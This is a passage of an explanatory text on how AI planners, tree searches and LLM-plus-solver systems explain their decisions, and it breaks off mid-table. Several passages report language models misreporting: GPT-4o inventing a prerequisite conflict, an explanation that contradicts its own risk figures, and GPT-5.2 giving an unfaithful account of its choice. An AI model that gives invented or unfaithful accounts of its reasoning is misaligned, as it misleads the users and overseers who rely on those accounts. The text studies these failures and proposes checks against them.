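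Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the method can return an action whenever someone interrupts it, but is guaranteed to find the best one only with unlimited time. Its early averages can be quite inaccurate. For example, if the program picks the crew's second job at random from those that might fit, starting with an office averages about 88 points and starting with the hospital averages 104, a gap of about 16. The gap is only 7 when the crew chooses its second job well.

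### What 900 visits against 100 can show

Suppose an agent playing a game runs 1,000 simulations, each ending in a win (1) or a loss (0). The 900 simulations of move a average 0.58, and the 100 of move b average 0.50. The agent plays a, and someone asks why it didn't play b.

After n simulations, an average win rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far chance typically moves it. The standard error is about 0.016 for a, 0.05 for b, and 0.053 for the difference between them. The observed difference of 0.08 is only 1.5 times its standard error. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.18, so b could be as good as a or slightly better.

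Even this calculation is rough, because it treats the simulations as independent. The program changes what it tries after b as results come in, and it gives b fewer simulations after a run of unlucky results, which tends to leave b's average too low.

The visit counts depend heavily on c, and they don't mean that a is nine times as good as b or has a 90% chance of being the better move. With c at 0.46, both moves score about 0.62 at these counts, so the search is in balance. If the averages stayed the same, b would get about 30 visits with c at 0.2 and about 230 with c at 1. An explanation that the agent preferred a by 900 to 100 therefore partly reflects the value a programmer chose for c.

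Averages without visit counts can be just as misleading. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that explains moves in over 1,400 games. In one position from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the chosen move had an estimated 55% chance of winning after 1,111 visits. The program labelled 89 of the 221 available moves a "highly likely win", including one with an estimate of 100%. The search ran only 4,671 simulations in total, so many of those estimates probably came from a handful of visits.

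### What to report instead

The *expected line of play* is the sequence of events the agent predicts will follow its move. The program can find it by following the most visited action at each step of the tree. Later steps are less reliable than earlier ones because fewer simulations reach them. When chance matters, an explanation needs more than one line, so the crew's should include both the five-hour and the six-hour case.

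Tree search can sometimes prove how a line of play will end. One version of the search used by Kowalski and colleagues also stores the lowest and highest results still possible after each move. In a game of Breakthrough, these bounds showed that the chosen move forced a win in two turns, and the explanation listed the likely moves. The simulations alone would have given an estimated win rate of about 73%.

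The most useful fact about the foil is often which reply makes it a poor choice. Suppose that in 60 of b's 100 simulations the opponent answered with move r, and the agent won 24 of them. It won 26 of the other 40. The agent's average is then 0.50 overall but only 0.40 against r, which a good opponent would play. To show that r refutes b, the search has to find that r leaves the agent worse off whatever it does next. A single losing line isn't enough, because the agent might have a better answer. In a problem without an opponent, a chance event can take the place of the reply. If the crew did an office first and the hospital second, it would run out of time in half of all cases and end with 50.

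The agent can also search the foil further before answering. If b also had 900 simulations and still averaged 0.50, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors. If b's average rose to 0.57, the agent should answer that the two moves are about equally good.

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains how tree search dispatches shared vehicles. A dispatcher can ask why a passenger wasn't given a different vehicle. The system checks the tree for violated constraints and delays, and it can continue the search from the alternative if the original search hadn't explored it enough. One answer reports an average delay of 23 minutes and a vehicle that misses the requested time in about 10% of cases. The system calculates such percentages from nodes in the tree. Because the search selects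 which branches to explore, the percentage isn't necessarily the passenger's chance of being late.

In their study, 82 people rated these explanations above both a map and a picture of the search tree for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. The researchers did not test whether participants could predict the system's choices.

Later systems use language models to handle more open-ended questions. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each question into a logical query, which ordinary code checked against the tree. On 620 test questions, this method scored 72% on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 42% for GPT-4o alone.

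Lu and colleagues removed the logic and let a language model explain the recorded statistics directly. They tested it on 21 questions about an agent crossing slippery ice, and 15 answers mentioned all the evidence the researchers had looked for. But an answer can mention the evidence and still use it incorrectly. In their sample answer, the agent moved left because alternatives such as moving down were too risky. The answer gives the risk of moving left as 58.4%, but it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. If 34.1% is correct, moving down was less risky than moving left, and the stated reason is false.

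### Splitting the value by type of reward

A single average also hides what the agent expects to gain. *Reward decomposition* keeps a separate total for each type of reward, and the totals add up to the action's overall value. In the crew's problem with the uncertain repair, the result is:

| Type of reward | Hospital first | Office first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 66 | 0 | +66 |
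| Offices | 25 | 100 | −75 |
| School | 16 | 0 | +16 |
| Total | 107 | 100 | +7 |

The 25 and the 16 are averages, because the crew reaches an office half the time and the school half the time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of comparison and a more compact version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here it needs both advantages, because the hospital's 66 is less than the 75 lost at the offices.

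Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their 124 participants, none of them computer science students, watched an agent choose targets in a simple strategy game. One group saw bars for six types of expected reward, another saw maps of what the agent's estimates were sensitive to, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. When asked afterwards to describe how the agent made decisions, people who had seen both gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither.

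The agent also wrongly predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned its estimates while still making random moves. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the reward bars, but it would have been very hard to find from the agent's actions, which looked sensible.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found a compatible result in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In two user studies, reward decomposition helped participants identify an agent's priorities more than summaries of its behaviour in important situations did.

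Someone has to choose the types, and a broad type such as "service quality" may hide the trade-off that matters. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model do this by rewriting the code for a controller's reward as several named parts. Running the old and new code on the same cases is a useful check that the parts add up to the original reward.

### Asking a planner for a different plan

An automated planner starts with a description of the current situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can be taken, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. On hard problems, it often returns a good plan without proving it optimal.

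Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions. Roughly 90% were about why the plan did one thing and not another. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, they answer such questions by adding the alternative the person asked about (the foil) to the planning problem as a constraint and planning again, much as an agent would with a solver.

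In one warehouse example, a robot called Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into a 20-minute plan, although the other robot, Jerry, needs the shelf only at the end. Someone asks why Tom doesn't wait at least eight more minutes. To answer, the program makes the action available only after that time and adds its completion to the goal. In the new plan, Tom is in Jerry's way when Jerry needs to reach the shelf, and the delivery finishes about 7.5 minutes later. Tom also does nothing useful with the extra time. The planner stays the same, and anyone can compare the two plans action by action.

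As with a solver, the comparison can mislead if either search stops early. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 restricted problems automatically, and the planner found no plan for 86 of them within the time limit. Some restrictions improved the plan. In one logistics problem, replacing an action shortened the plan from about 256 time units to 171.

A planner may also satisfy a foil by including the requested action and then undoing it. The method doesn't rule this out, so someone should check whether the action contributes anything before reporting its cost.

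In a second study, ten people saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Both groups saw contrastive plans, so the study mainly tested the highlighting. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the same approach to systems with continuously changing quantities.

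When no plan can meet all of a person's goals, the explanation can name the goals that conflict. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking and the match both need the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is that they would have to give up the match. Language models translate the question and the answer, while a planning algorithm finds the conflict. Untrained users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so the system suggests some.

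A contrastive question can also shorten the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. One agent gives six reasons when asked why it fetched its own staff card on the way to getting coffee, but only two when asked why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, namely that it had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff found some evidence that people prefer the contrastive answers. In some situations, giving people the full explanation was worse than giving them none.

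### When people have a different problem in mind

A plan can be optimal and still look wrong to someone who believes different facts. Suppose the hospital repair is certain to take six hours but the manager thinks it takes five. In her version of the problem, the crew could do the hospital and an office, so sending it to two offices makes no sense. Telling her that the repair takes six hours will help, because the two offices are then the best plan in her version too. A proof that the offices are optimal in the agent's version won't help her, because it doesn't correct her mistake about the repair time.

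Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this *model reconciliation* (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 2017). Their method compares the agent's planning model with the person's and looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the agent's plan optimal in it. If the manager also thought the school was worth 20 instead of 32, the agent wouldn't need to correct that mistake, because the offices would win either way.

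In their example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. One action, "tuck", does both. The person knows about neither requirement and thinks that tucking affects only the arm. To justify its plan of tucking and then moving, the robot only needs to say that moving requires a tucked arm.

But that explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If she later learns that the robot must also lower its body, the plan will seem to lack a step, because she still doesn't know that tucking lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish the shortest sufficient explanation from a longer one that no further correction can invalidate.

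Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a second paper with the same main title. Participants explained a rescue robot's route to a teammate whose map didn't show where rubble had blocked or opened paths. The twelve who could explain as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. Ten others, who had to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the shortest sufficient explanation.

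In another experiment, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were optimal, with points for correct answers and a small deduction for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. The published results include no comparison with people who judged the same routes unaided, so it's hard to tell how much the explanations helped.

The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route people expected. Those routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes. Explaining the best routes took an average of 2.5 map corrections.

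The method needs to know what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume this information is available, but in practice the agent has to ask or guess. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that people may find one correction more helpful than another of the same size. The person may also be right and the agent wrong. If the repair really takes five hours, the agent should correct its own data instead of persuading the manager that it takes six.

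### Controllers that replan at every step

Many controllers plan some way ahead, carry out only the first action, observe what happens and plan again. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) gives once a second as an example of how often a planner might do this. Engineers call the approach *receding-horizon control* or model predictive control. At each step, the controller chooses the actions that minimize:

total cost over the next H steps + terminal cost of the situation at the end

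H is the *horizon*. The *terminal cost* represents the cost of everything that happens after the horizon. Maximization problems use a terminal value instead. Either the horizon or the terminal value can determine the first action.

Suppose the crew's controller looks only six hours ahead in the ten-hour day, and the hospital repair takes six hours. Only one job fits within that six-hour horizon.

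| Value given to the rest of the day | Hospital first | Office first | First job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 50 | Hospital |
| 10 per remaining hour | 66 + 40 = 106 | 50 + 50 = 100 | Hospital |
| Best real use of the remaining hours | 66 + 32 = 98 | 50 + 50 = 100 | Office |

The controller in the first row goes to the hospital because it ignores the rest of the day. The one in the second row uses the shadow price from the linear relaxation, which overvalues the four hours left after the hospital. Only the controller in the last row chooses the better plan. A controller with a five-hour horizon and no terminal value would never start the hospital job, however valuable the job or long the day, because it could not finish the job within the horizon.

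The explanation "The hospital was the most valuable job" leaves out the planning horizon and the terminal value, either of which may have caused the action. We can test this by running the same step again, once with a longer horizon and once with a different terminal value. If the first action changes in either run, the explanation should mention the setting responsible, as in "The controller planned six hours ahead and gave no value to the time after that."

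The later actions in a controller's current plan are only a forecast. An office told it is next may lose its place when a new request arrives, even if nothing has gone wrong. The record has to include the data and the plan at each step, since the final sequence of actions may not match any plan the controller made.

### Learned values inside the search

Many tree searches replace the rollout with a *learned value function*, usually a neural network trained to estimate how well things will go from a given situation. It serves the same purpose as a terminal value, but nobody wrote down the rule behind it.

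Every method described above can explain a choice only as far as the network's estimates. The expected line of play may end, six moves ahead, in a position that the network rates at 0.58, and nothing in the tree explains that rating. Likewise, the reply that refutes the foil may do so only because the network gives the resulting position a low estimate.

Searching the foil further helps less than it would with real outcomes. If the network underrates positions after b by 0.10, more simulations will make b's average steadier but leave it about 0.10 too low, unless the search reaches positions where the result is certain. The standard errors calculated earlier would shrink, making the wrong answer look more reliable. Some programs also use a network to decide which moves to try first, so a low visit count may partly reflect the network's predictions from before the search.

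Designers can make the estimates easier to inspect. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, trained agents to calculate an action's value from predictions about features that people had chosen. An explanation can then compare what the agent expects to follow from two actions, but it does not show why the agent expects this or whether it is right.

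*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to generate pictures of how the surroundings should have looked for an agent to take the action a person expected. The agent followed a learned policy and didn't search a tree. In a study, 70 people tried to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. Half of them, or slightly more, saw the pictures, which significantly improved their understanding. But the pictures come from a learned model too, and the researchers had deliberately trained the agent to rely on one fixed layout, which probably made its failures easier to trace.

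The network's estimates can be checked directly against outcomes in similar situations. If positions rated 0.58 led to wins about 58% of the time, there is some reason to trust the estimate as a forecast, although the agent still can't say what in the position produced it.

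## Putting the solver's results into words

When an agent reruns the solver to answer a question, it gets back either a total and a list of variable values or a list of conflicting constraints. The hospital's manager needs a few sentences she can understand. A language model can write them in seconds, but it can just as easily write sentences that the solver's output doesn't support. The unsupported sentences read as well as the supported ones, so anyone who relies on the answer needs to know which parts the solver computed.

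### Translate, solve, report

In most systems for this job, a language model translates the question into a change to the formulation, the solver runs on the changed problem, and the language model turns the results into an answer. For the hospital manager's question, the language model would add the constraint a = 1 and report that the best plan with the hospital is worth 2 less.

The solver's part is usually the most reliable. The model can make mistakes before the solver runs, by adding a constraint that doesn't match the question, or afterward, by claiming more than the results show.

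Microsoft built OptiGuide, an early system of this kind, for planners who assign servers to its data centres. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a coffee company. A user asks what would happen if the company banned shipments from one supplier to one roastery. GPT-4 writes a line of code that sets those shipments to zero, a safeguard checks the code, and the solver runs again. GPT-4 then compares the new plan and its cost with the old ones.

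In tests, OptiGuide passed a group of closely related questions only if it answered all of them correctly. Using GPT-4 and ten worked examples from the same group, it passed 93% of the time. With examples from other groups, it passed at most 84% of the time. Those scores are now mostly of historical interest, but two of the reported problems don't depend on the model's age. Some code ran without errors but was completely wrong, and some questions were ambiguous. For example, "fifteen days earlier" could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline.

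### What the solver computes and what the model writes

Two systems from 2025 divide the work differently.

| System | Who changes the formulation | What is computed | What is only written |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiGuide | The language model writes code | The new plan and its cost | The final answer |
| OptiChat | Prewritten functions for most questions, model-written code for "why not?" | New plans, conflict sets, shadow prices, smallest repairs | The final answer, and all replies to general questions about the model |
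| Explainable Operations Research | The language model writes code that adds or deletes constraints | Both plans' costs, and a count of changes to the formulation | Reasons for the change, reasons for the result, and an impact rating |

*OptiChat* (2025) uses prewritten functions to look up data, repair infeasible problems, report sensitivity and test what-if changes. The language model only picks the function and fills in the names and numbers. If someone asks for a sensitivity analysis of an integer problem, the system replies that it can't provide one and suggests testing a specific change instead. This avoids the misleading shadow prices that a linear relaxation would give.

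"Why not?" questions can involve any alternative a user thinks of, so the language model writes the new constraints itself. On 172 questions about 24 optimization models, the best language model tested, OpenAI's o3, answered 78.4% of the "why not?" questions correctly, compared with 87.2% to 97.4% for each other type. When the researchers removed the functions and let o3 write all the code, its accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4% to zero. Its accuracy on what-if questions rose slightly, from 87.2% to 92.3%, so the functions seem to matter most when the method requires specialist knowledge.

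One of the two worked examples in OptiChat's instructions for "why not?" questions gets the foil backwards. The user asks why production cost shouldn't be larger than transportation cost. The foil is a plan in which production cost is larger, but the sample code requires it to be smaller or equal. The original plan already meets that condition, so the solver would return the same total as before, and the user might conclude that the alternative adds no cost.

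*Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents the third system, Explainable Operations Research. With one worked example, GPT-4-Turbo reached the correct optimal value on 95.3% of 300 questions about 30 problems in this system, compared with 88.0% on its own and 69.3% in OptiGuide. A second agent reviews the code, but it is instructed to check only whether the code is safe to run, not whether it answers the question.

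Experts also rated each system's explanations of the results, counting only runs with the correct value. They gave the new system 9.35 out of 10, OptiGuide 7.61 and the plain model 6.90. But the researchers' example shows that an explanation can score well on clarity and depth and still contain untested claims.

An airline has to carry 10,000 passengers. A Type A aircraft carries 500 and costs $10,000 to operate, and a Type B carries 200 and costs $5,000. The cheapest plan uses 20 Type A aircraft and costs $200,000. A user asks how the fleet should change if the airline can operate at most 15 of Type A and 30 of Type B. A reader can check the main claims in the system's answer by solving the problem again.

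| Claim in the answer | Source | What solving again shows |
|---|---|---|
| The cost rises to $215,000 | Solver | Correct |
| The two limits together forced a costlier plan | Language model | Only the Type A limit did; without the Type B limit, the cost is still $215,000 |
| The impact is about 8 on a scale of 1 to 10 | Language model | Nothing, because no run could confirm or refute it |
| Maintenance or cost may be behind the limits | Language model | Nothing, because the user gave no reason |

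The answer also omits how many aircraft of each type to operate, which was the question. Two plans tie, one with 15 Type A and 13 Type B aircraft and the other with 14 Type A and 15 Type B.

The system supports its rating of 8 with a count of how many entries in the formulation changed. The count is actually computed, but it measures the size of the edit, not its effect on the decision. Raising the hospital's value from 66 to either 67 or 69 changes one number, but only the increase to 69 sends the crew somewhere else.

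### An invented reason in a degree plan

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (October 2026) describes LLMxMIP, which adds a language model to the conflict-set method that Lera-Leri and colleagues used on project schedules. One of its two test problems is planning a degree in information and communication technology at Western Sydney University. The solver chooses courses for six semesters so that the student's skills match a chosen job as closely as possible.

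In the example, a student who wants to be a software engineer takes Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. Suppose she asks why it isn't in semester 3. It could have been, because the first course that depends on it comes in semester 4 and the plan would match her chosen job equally well. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o only the data and the finished plan, it wrongly answered that the move would "violate prerequisite timing for other subjects". The researchers attribute this error to the model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes, in this case that something must be wrong with semester 3.

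LLMxMIP queries the solver before answering the student. The solver finds no conflict with semester 3, so the system answers that her alternative is just as good.

If she took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, however, she couldn't complete the degree. Two follow-up courses require it and run only in spring, so she couldn't take either before semester 6. She needs one of them before Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn, and the last autumn semester is the fifth. The conflict set contains eight constraints besides her request, and a student who hears only some of them may not see why the plan fails.

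The researchers gave GPT-4o these reasons either as a plain list of sentences or as a list with a description of which constraints share variables, which they call a graph of reasons. For the semester 4 question, the explanation written from the list mentioned three of the eight reasons, and the one written from the graph mentioned all eight. The averages come from 65 pairs of explanations.

| | Plain list | Graph of reasons |
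|---|---|---|
| Degree planning: reasons mentioned | 64% | 84% |
| Degree planning: length in words | 62 | 82 |
| Degree planning: years of schooling needed | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| Project scheduling: reasons mentioned | 69% | 85% |
| Project scheduling: length in words | 85 | 107 |
| Project scheduling: years of schooling needed | 16.5 | 15.6 |

With fewer than five reasons, the plain list worked just as well. The graph helped most with five to ten.

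The years of schooling come from a standard readability formula based on sentence length and long words. The measure is crude, but a score of 21 years is poor for text meant for undergraduates.

These figures don't show that the graph made explanations more accurate. The paper's abstract reports fewer errors, but the published measurements cover only completeness, length and readability. An explanation that gave every real reason plus an invented one would still score 100% for completeness. The comparison also left out questions that involve no conflict, like the one about semester 3, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o invents a reason when answering them.

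The researchers chose GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because it led a public ranking in March 2025. Newer models will probably do better with a plain list. In the OptiChat tests, GPT-4o answered 54.1% of the "why not?" questions correctly, far fewer than o3, which is well behind the models of late 2026. But even a much better model can't reliably determine from one finished plan that another plan ties with it. It has to solve the problem or call a solver, so it makes sense to keep that step however good the model is.

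### Whether models can explain their own choices

A language model can also explain its own actions. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these *self-explanations*, and two papers from 2026 set out much of the disagreement.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether a self-explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

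(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it removes 30% of the errors, so the score is 30% (0.09 ÷ 0.30). Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. The difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

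In the same tests, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it wouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) calls models' explanations of their own answers "questionably faithful". It argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. The paper criticizes the usual tests of faithfulness because a model may answer differently when it runs again or when someone removes a comma, and because artificial test cases can give it clues.

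Mayne and colleagues avoid some of these problems. Their main tests use real records, and they estimate that random variation between runs explains less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked for it. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Mayne and colleagues accept that a good average may not be enough where safety is critical, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations can be useful if people treat them as arguments to examine.

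When a decision went through a solver, this dispute is about how the agent formulated the problem, since anyone can check the optimum by solving again. The agent's own account may be the only explanation of why it ruled out overtime or gave no value to a partial repair, and that account could be wrong.

Changing the request and running the agent again can test such an account. Suppose the agent writes that it ruled out overtime because the request didn't mention any. If that is right, adding "overtime costs 12 per hour" to the request should make the agent allow overtime in its formulation. The scores above are only a rough guide to how often such accounts are correct, because they come from questions with two possible answers, and writing a formulation involves many choices.

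### What different people need to know

Aydın and colleagues divide the people who need an explanation into four roles: the model owner, who designs the system or commissions it; the operator, who uses it day to day; the affected party, who lives with the result; and the oversight body, such as a regulator or auditor.

| Recipient | What they need | Example for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Whether the formulation matches the real rules | "The model gives no credit for a half-finished repair." |
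| Operator (the dispatcher) | Whether the plan will hold, and what to do if it doesn't | "The two office jobs fill the whole day, so any delay means one won't be finished." |
| Affected party (the hospital's manager) | Why it happened, whether it was fair, and what would change it | "Only the school fits beside your repair. With one more hour, the crew would have come." |
| Oversight body | Evidence that the rules were followed | The saved formulation, data, solver status and approvals |

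A user's role is only a starting point for deciding what to explain, because the same dispatcher may want a one-line summary on a normal day and a list of binding constraints when a plan fails.

In one case from Aydın and colleagues, a delivery driver expects Route A but gets Route B. They suggest telling the driver, "Route B was chosen because Route A is affected by road construction today." This explanation is short, takes account of the driver's local knowledge, and requires no mathematics. It is also easy to test by restoring Route A's normal travel time and solving again, since if the solver still picks Route B, the construction wasn't the reason.

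An accurate explanation can still leave out what people most want to know. After a disaster, a relief agency may hold back supplies in case of a second emergency. People without clean water may see this as neglect, even though the model owner considers the reserve sensible. They need to know when the agency will release the supplies, which the formulation may not specify.

### What European law requires

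For some decisions, people have a legal right to an explanation they can understand. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

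The company that controls the data must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to a summary published by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The customer must be able to tell which of her personal data was used in the decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because they aren't concise and intelligible enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that if the company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority for assessment rather than simply refuse.

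The case was about a credit score, not a solver, and it concerns automated decisions about individuals. It might apply to a patient's surgery date, but probably not to which office gets a repair first. Where it does apply, sending someone the equations or the search log would not be enough. Neither would a readable account that left out what the system did, since the court asked for the procedure actually applied.

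### Checking each sentence against the solver

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a verification step whenever a language model puts another method's output into words. With a solver, this check can be very thorough:

1. Write down the question and the constraint that the model added for it. For a "why not?" question, check that the original plan breaks this constraint. The two offices break a = 1, as they should. In OptiChat's reversed example, the original plan satisfies the new constraint, which reveals the mistake before anyone runs the solver.
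2. Solve both problems and record whether each search finished. If the two totals are equal, report a tie and don't ask the model for a reason.
3. Split the draft answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "The crew ran out of time, so it chose the more valuable jobs" contains at least two.
4. For each claim, choose a run that could prove it wrong. Ordinary code can compare the numbers with the solver's output.
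5. Correct the claims that fail. If no run could test a claim, delete it or name the person or document it came from.
6. Look for missing facts that would change the reader's conclusion, such as a tie, an unfinished search or a limit that the agent chose.

A draft answer to the hospital's manager might contain these claims:

| Claim in the draft | Check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "The two offices are worth 100, and the best plan with your repair is worth 98." | Solve as it stands, then with a = 1 | Keep |
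| "Your repair and an office don't fit into ten hours." | Require the hospital and at least one office | Keep, since no plan exists |
| "On any longer day, the crew would have come." | Solve with 11 to 16 hours | Change to "with 11 hours", since the claim fails at 14 |
| "Your repair was less urgent." | Look for urgency in the formulation | Delete, since the formulation has no measure of urgency |
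| "Overtime wasn't possible." | Look for the source of the ten-hour limit | Change to "the agent assumed no overtime", unless someone confirmed it |

The last two claims are the easiest to miss because they sound like background, but they matter most to the manager. If her repair was urgent, or the crew could have worked an extra hour, she has grounds to ask for a different plan.

If the model later shortens the answer or rewrites it for someone else, the new version needs the same check. For example, "With 11 hours, the crew would have come" can easily turn into the false claim that the crew needed at least 11 hours.

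## Using explanations to find a wrong objective

In the early 1950s, George Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig had invented the simplex algorithm, a method for solving linear problems, so he decided to let a computer choose his diet. He told the story in a 1990 essay that the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. Diets leave people hungry, so he asked for the one that would make him feel fullest on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. The computer could choose from more than 500 foods, and its first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. The rest of the diet looked odd but possible.

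Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so the optimizer counted all of it as filling food. He took vinegar off the list, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much. After he limited bouillon to three cubes a day, the diet included two pounds of bran a day. After he limited bran, it included two pounds of molasses, which apparently had much the same nutritional content.

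The computer solved each problem correctly, but none was the problem Dantzig wanted solved. A mismatch between the solver's objective and what people want is called *objective misspecification*. An overseer, a person or body responsible for checking an agent's decisions, can use explanations to look for it.

### What the vinegar and the molasses had in common

| Prescription | Cause |
|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | An error in the data |
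| 200 bouillon cubes, then two pounds of bran | A missing limit |
| Two pounds of molasses | A close substitute for the food Dantzig had just limited |

These mistakes were easy to see because the plans were so extreme. In a linear problem, if a food adds more to the objective than anything else that uses the same calories, the best plan contains as much of it as the constraints allow. A person choosing a varied diet might have included a spoonful of vinegar, and the error in its water content would have made no visible difference, but the same error led the solver to make vinegar most of the diet. Anyone who asked how much each food contributed to the total would have identified the vinegar immediately.

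Adding limits makes a plan look more normal, but it may not correct the objective. With a limit on every food, Dantzig might have received a reasonable menu even though the objective still measured fullness badly. So it helps to solve again after adding each limit and see what replaces the limited item. If the replacement is a close substitute, the problem is probably in the objective.

### Reading a price as a value judgment

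The repair crew's plan contains nothing as absurd as the vinegar, so the overseer has to look more closely. On a ten-hour day, choosing the hospital lowers the score by 2 points. An office repair is worth 50 points, so under this formulation a gain of one twenty-fifth of an office repair is enough to justify leaving the hospital's generator broken.

Leaving out the hospital may be fine if it has a second generator. If the overseer finds it unacceptable, the objective is missing something, perhaps the danger to patients. One fix is to subtract 30 from the score of every plan that omits job A. The plan with the two offices then scores 70, so the optimizer chooses the plan with the hospital and the school, which scores 98.

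The size of the penalty is also a value judgment. Any penalty above 2 changes today's plan, but a penalty of 3 would still leave the hospital out on nine-hour and 14-hour days. The crew goes to the hospital on every day of six hours or more only if the penalty exceeds 16. On a 14-hour day with a penalty of 30, the crew does jobs worth 116 when it could have done jobs worth 132, and the overseer should know this before approving the penalty. The penalty also needs an independent reason, or it may just be an objective chosen after the fact.

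### Inferring an objective from many decisions

Past decisions are also evidence about values. Suppose the overseer knows what the offices and the school are worth but not the hospital. If the crew leaves out the hospital on a ten-hour day, the hospital's value is at most 68, because otherwise the hospital and the school would have beaten the two offices. If the crew goes to the hospital on an 11-hour day, its value is at least 50, because otherwise both offices would have been better. Together, these decisions put its value between 50 and 68.

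This method is useful when an agent chose its plans with a rule of thumb or a learned score, leaving no written objective to read. An overseer can also apply it to decisions people made before the agent took over. If the dispatcher always sent the crew to the hospital on ten-hour days, those decisions imply a value of at least 68, more than the 66 in the formulation.

More decisions don't always narrow the range. The crew goes to the hospital on the same days for any hospital value between 50 and 68, as long as each day has 6 to 16 hours, so more days with the same jobs couldn't distinguish 51 from 67. Changing the jobs could help. For example, if a four-hour job worth 40 replaced the school on a ten-hour day, the best plan would include the hospital only if it were worth at least 60.

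Some differences between objectives never affect a decision. For example, doubling all the values leaves the best plans unchanged. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) conclude that nobody can recover the true objective from decisions alone. At best, you can learn which choices it makes optimal. An objective that values every job at zero also fits any record perfectly, because all plans tie. A method therefore has to rule it out in advance.

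Real records often contain decisions that no single objective explains. Unlike inverse optimization for one decision, *data-driven inverse optimization* takes many decisions and looks for the values that fit them best overall. One common measure of fit is the average, over all the decisions, of:

value of the best plan available − value of the plan people chose

Both terms use the candidate values. Suppose the dispatcher chose the two offices on a 10-hour day, but the hospital and office B on a 14-hour day. The first choice implies that the hospital is worth at most 68, and the second implies that it is worth at least 82.

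| Candidate value for the hospital | Shortfall, 10-hour day | Shortfall, 14-hour day | Average |
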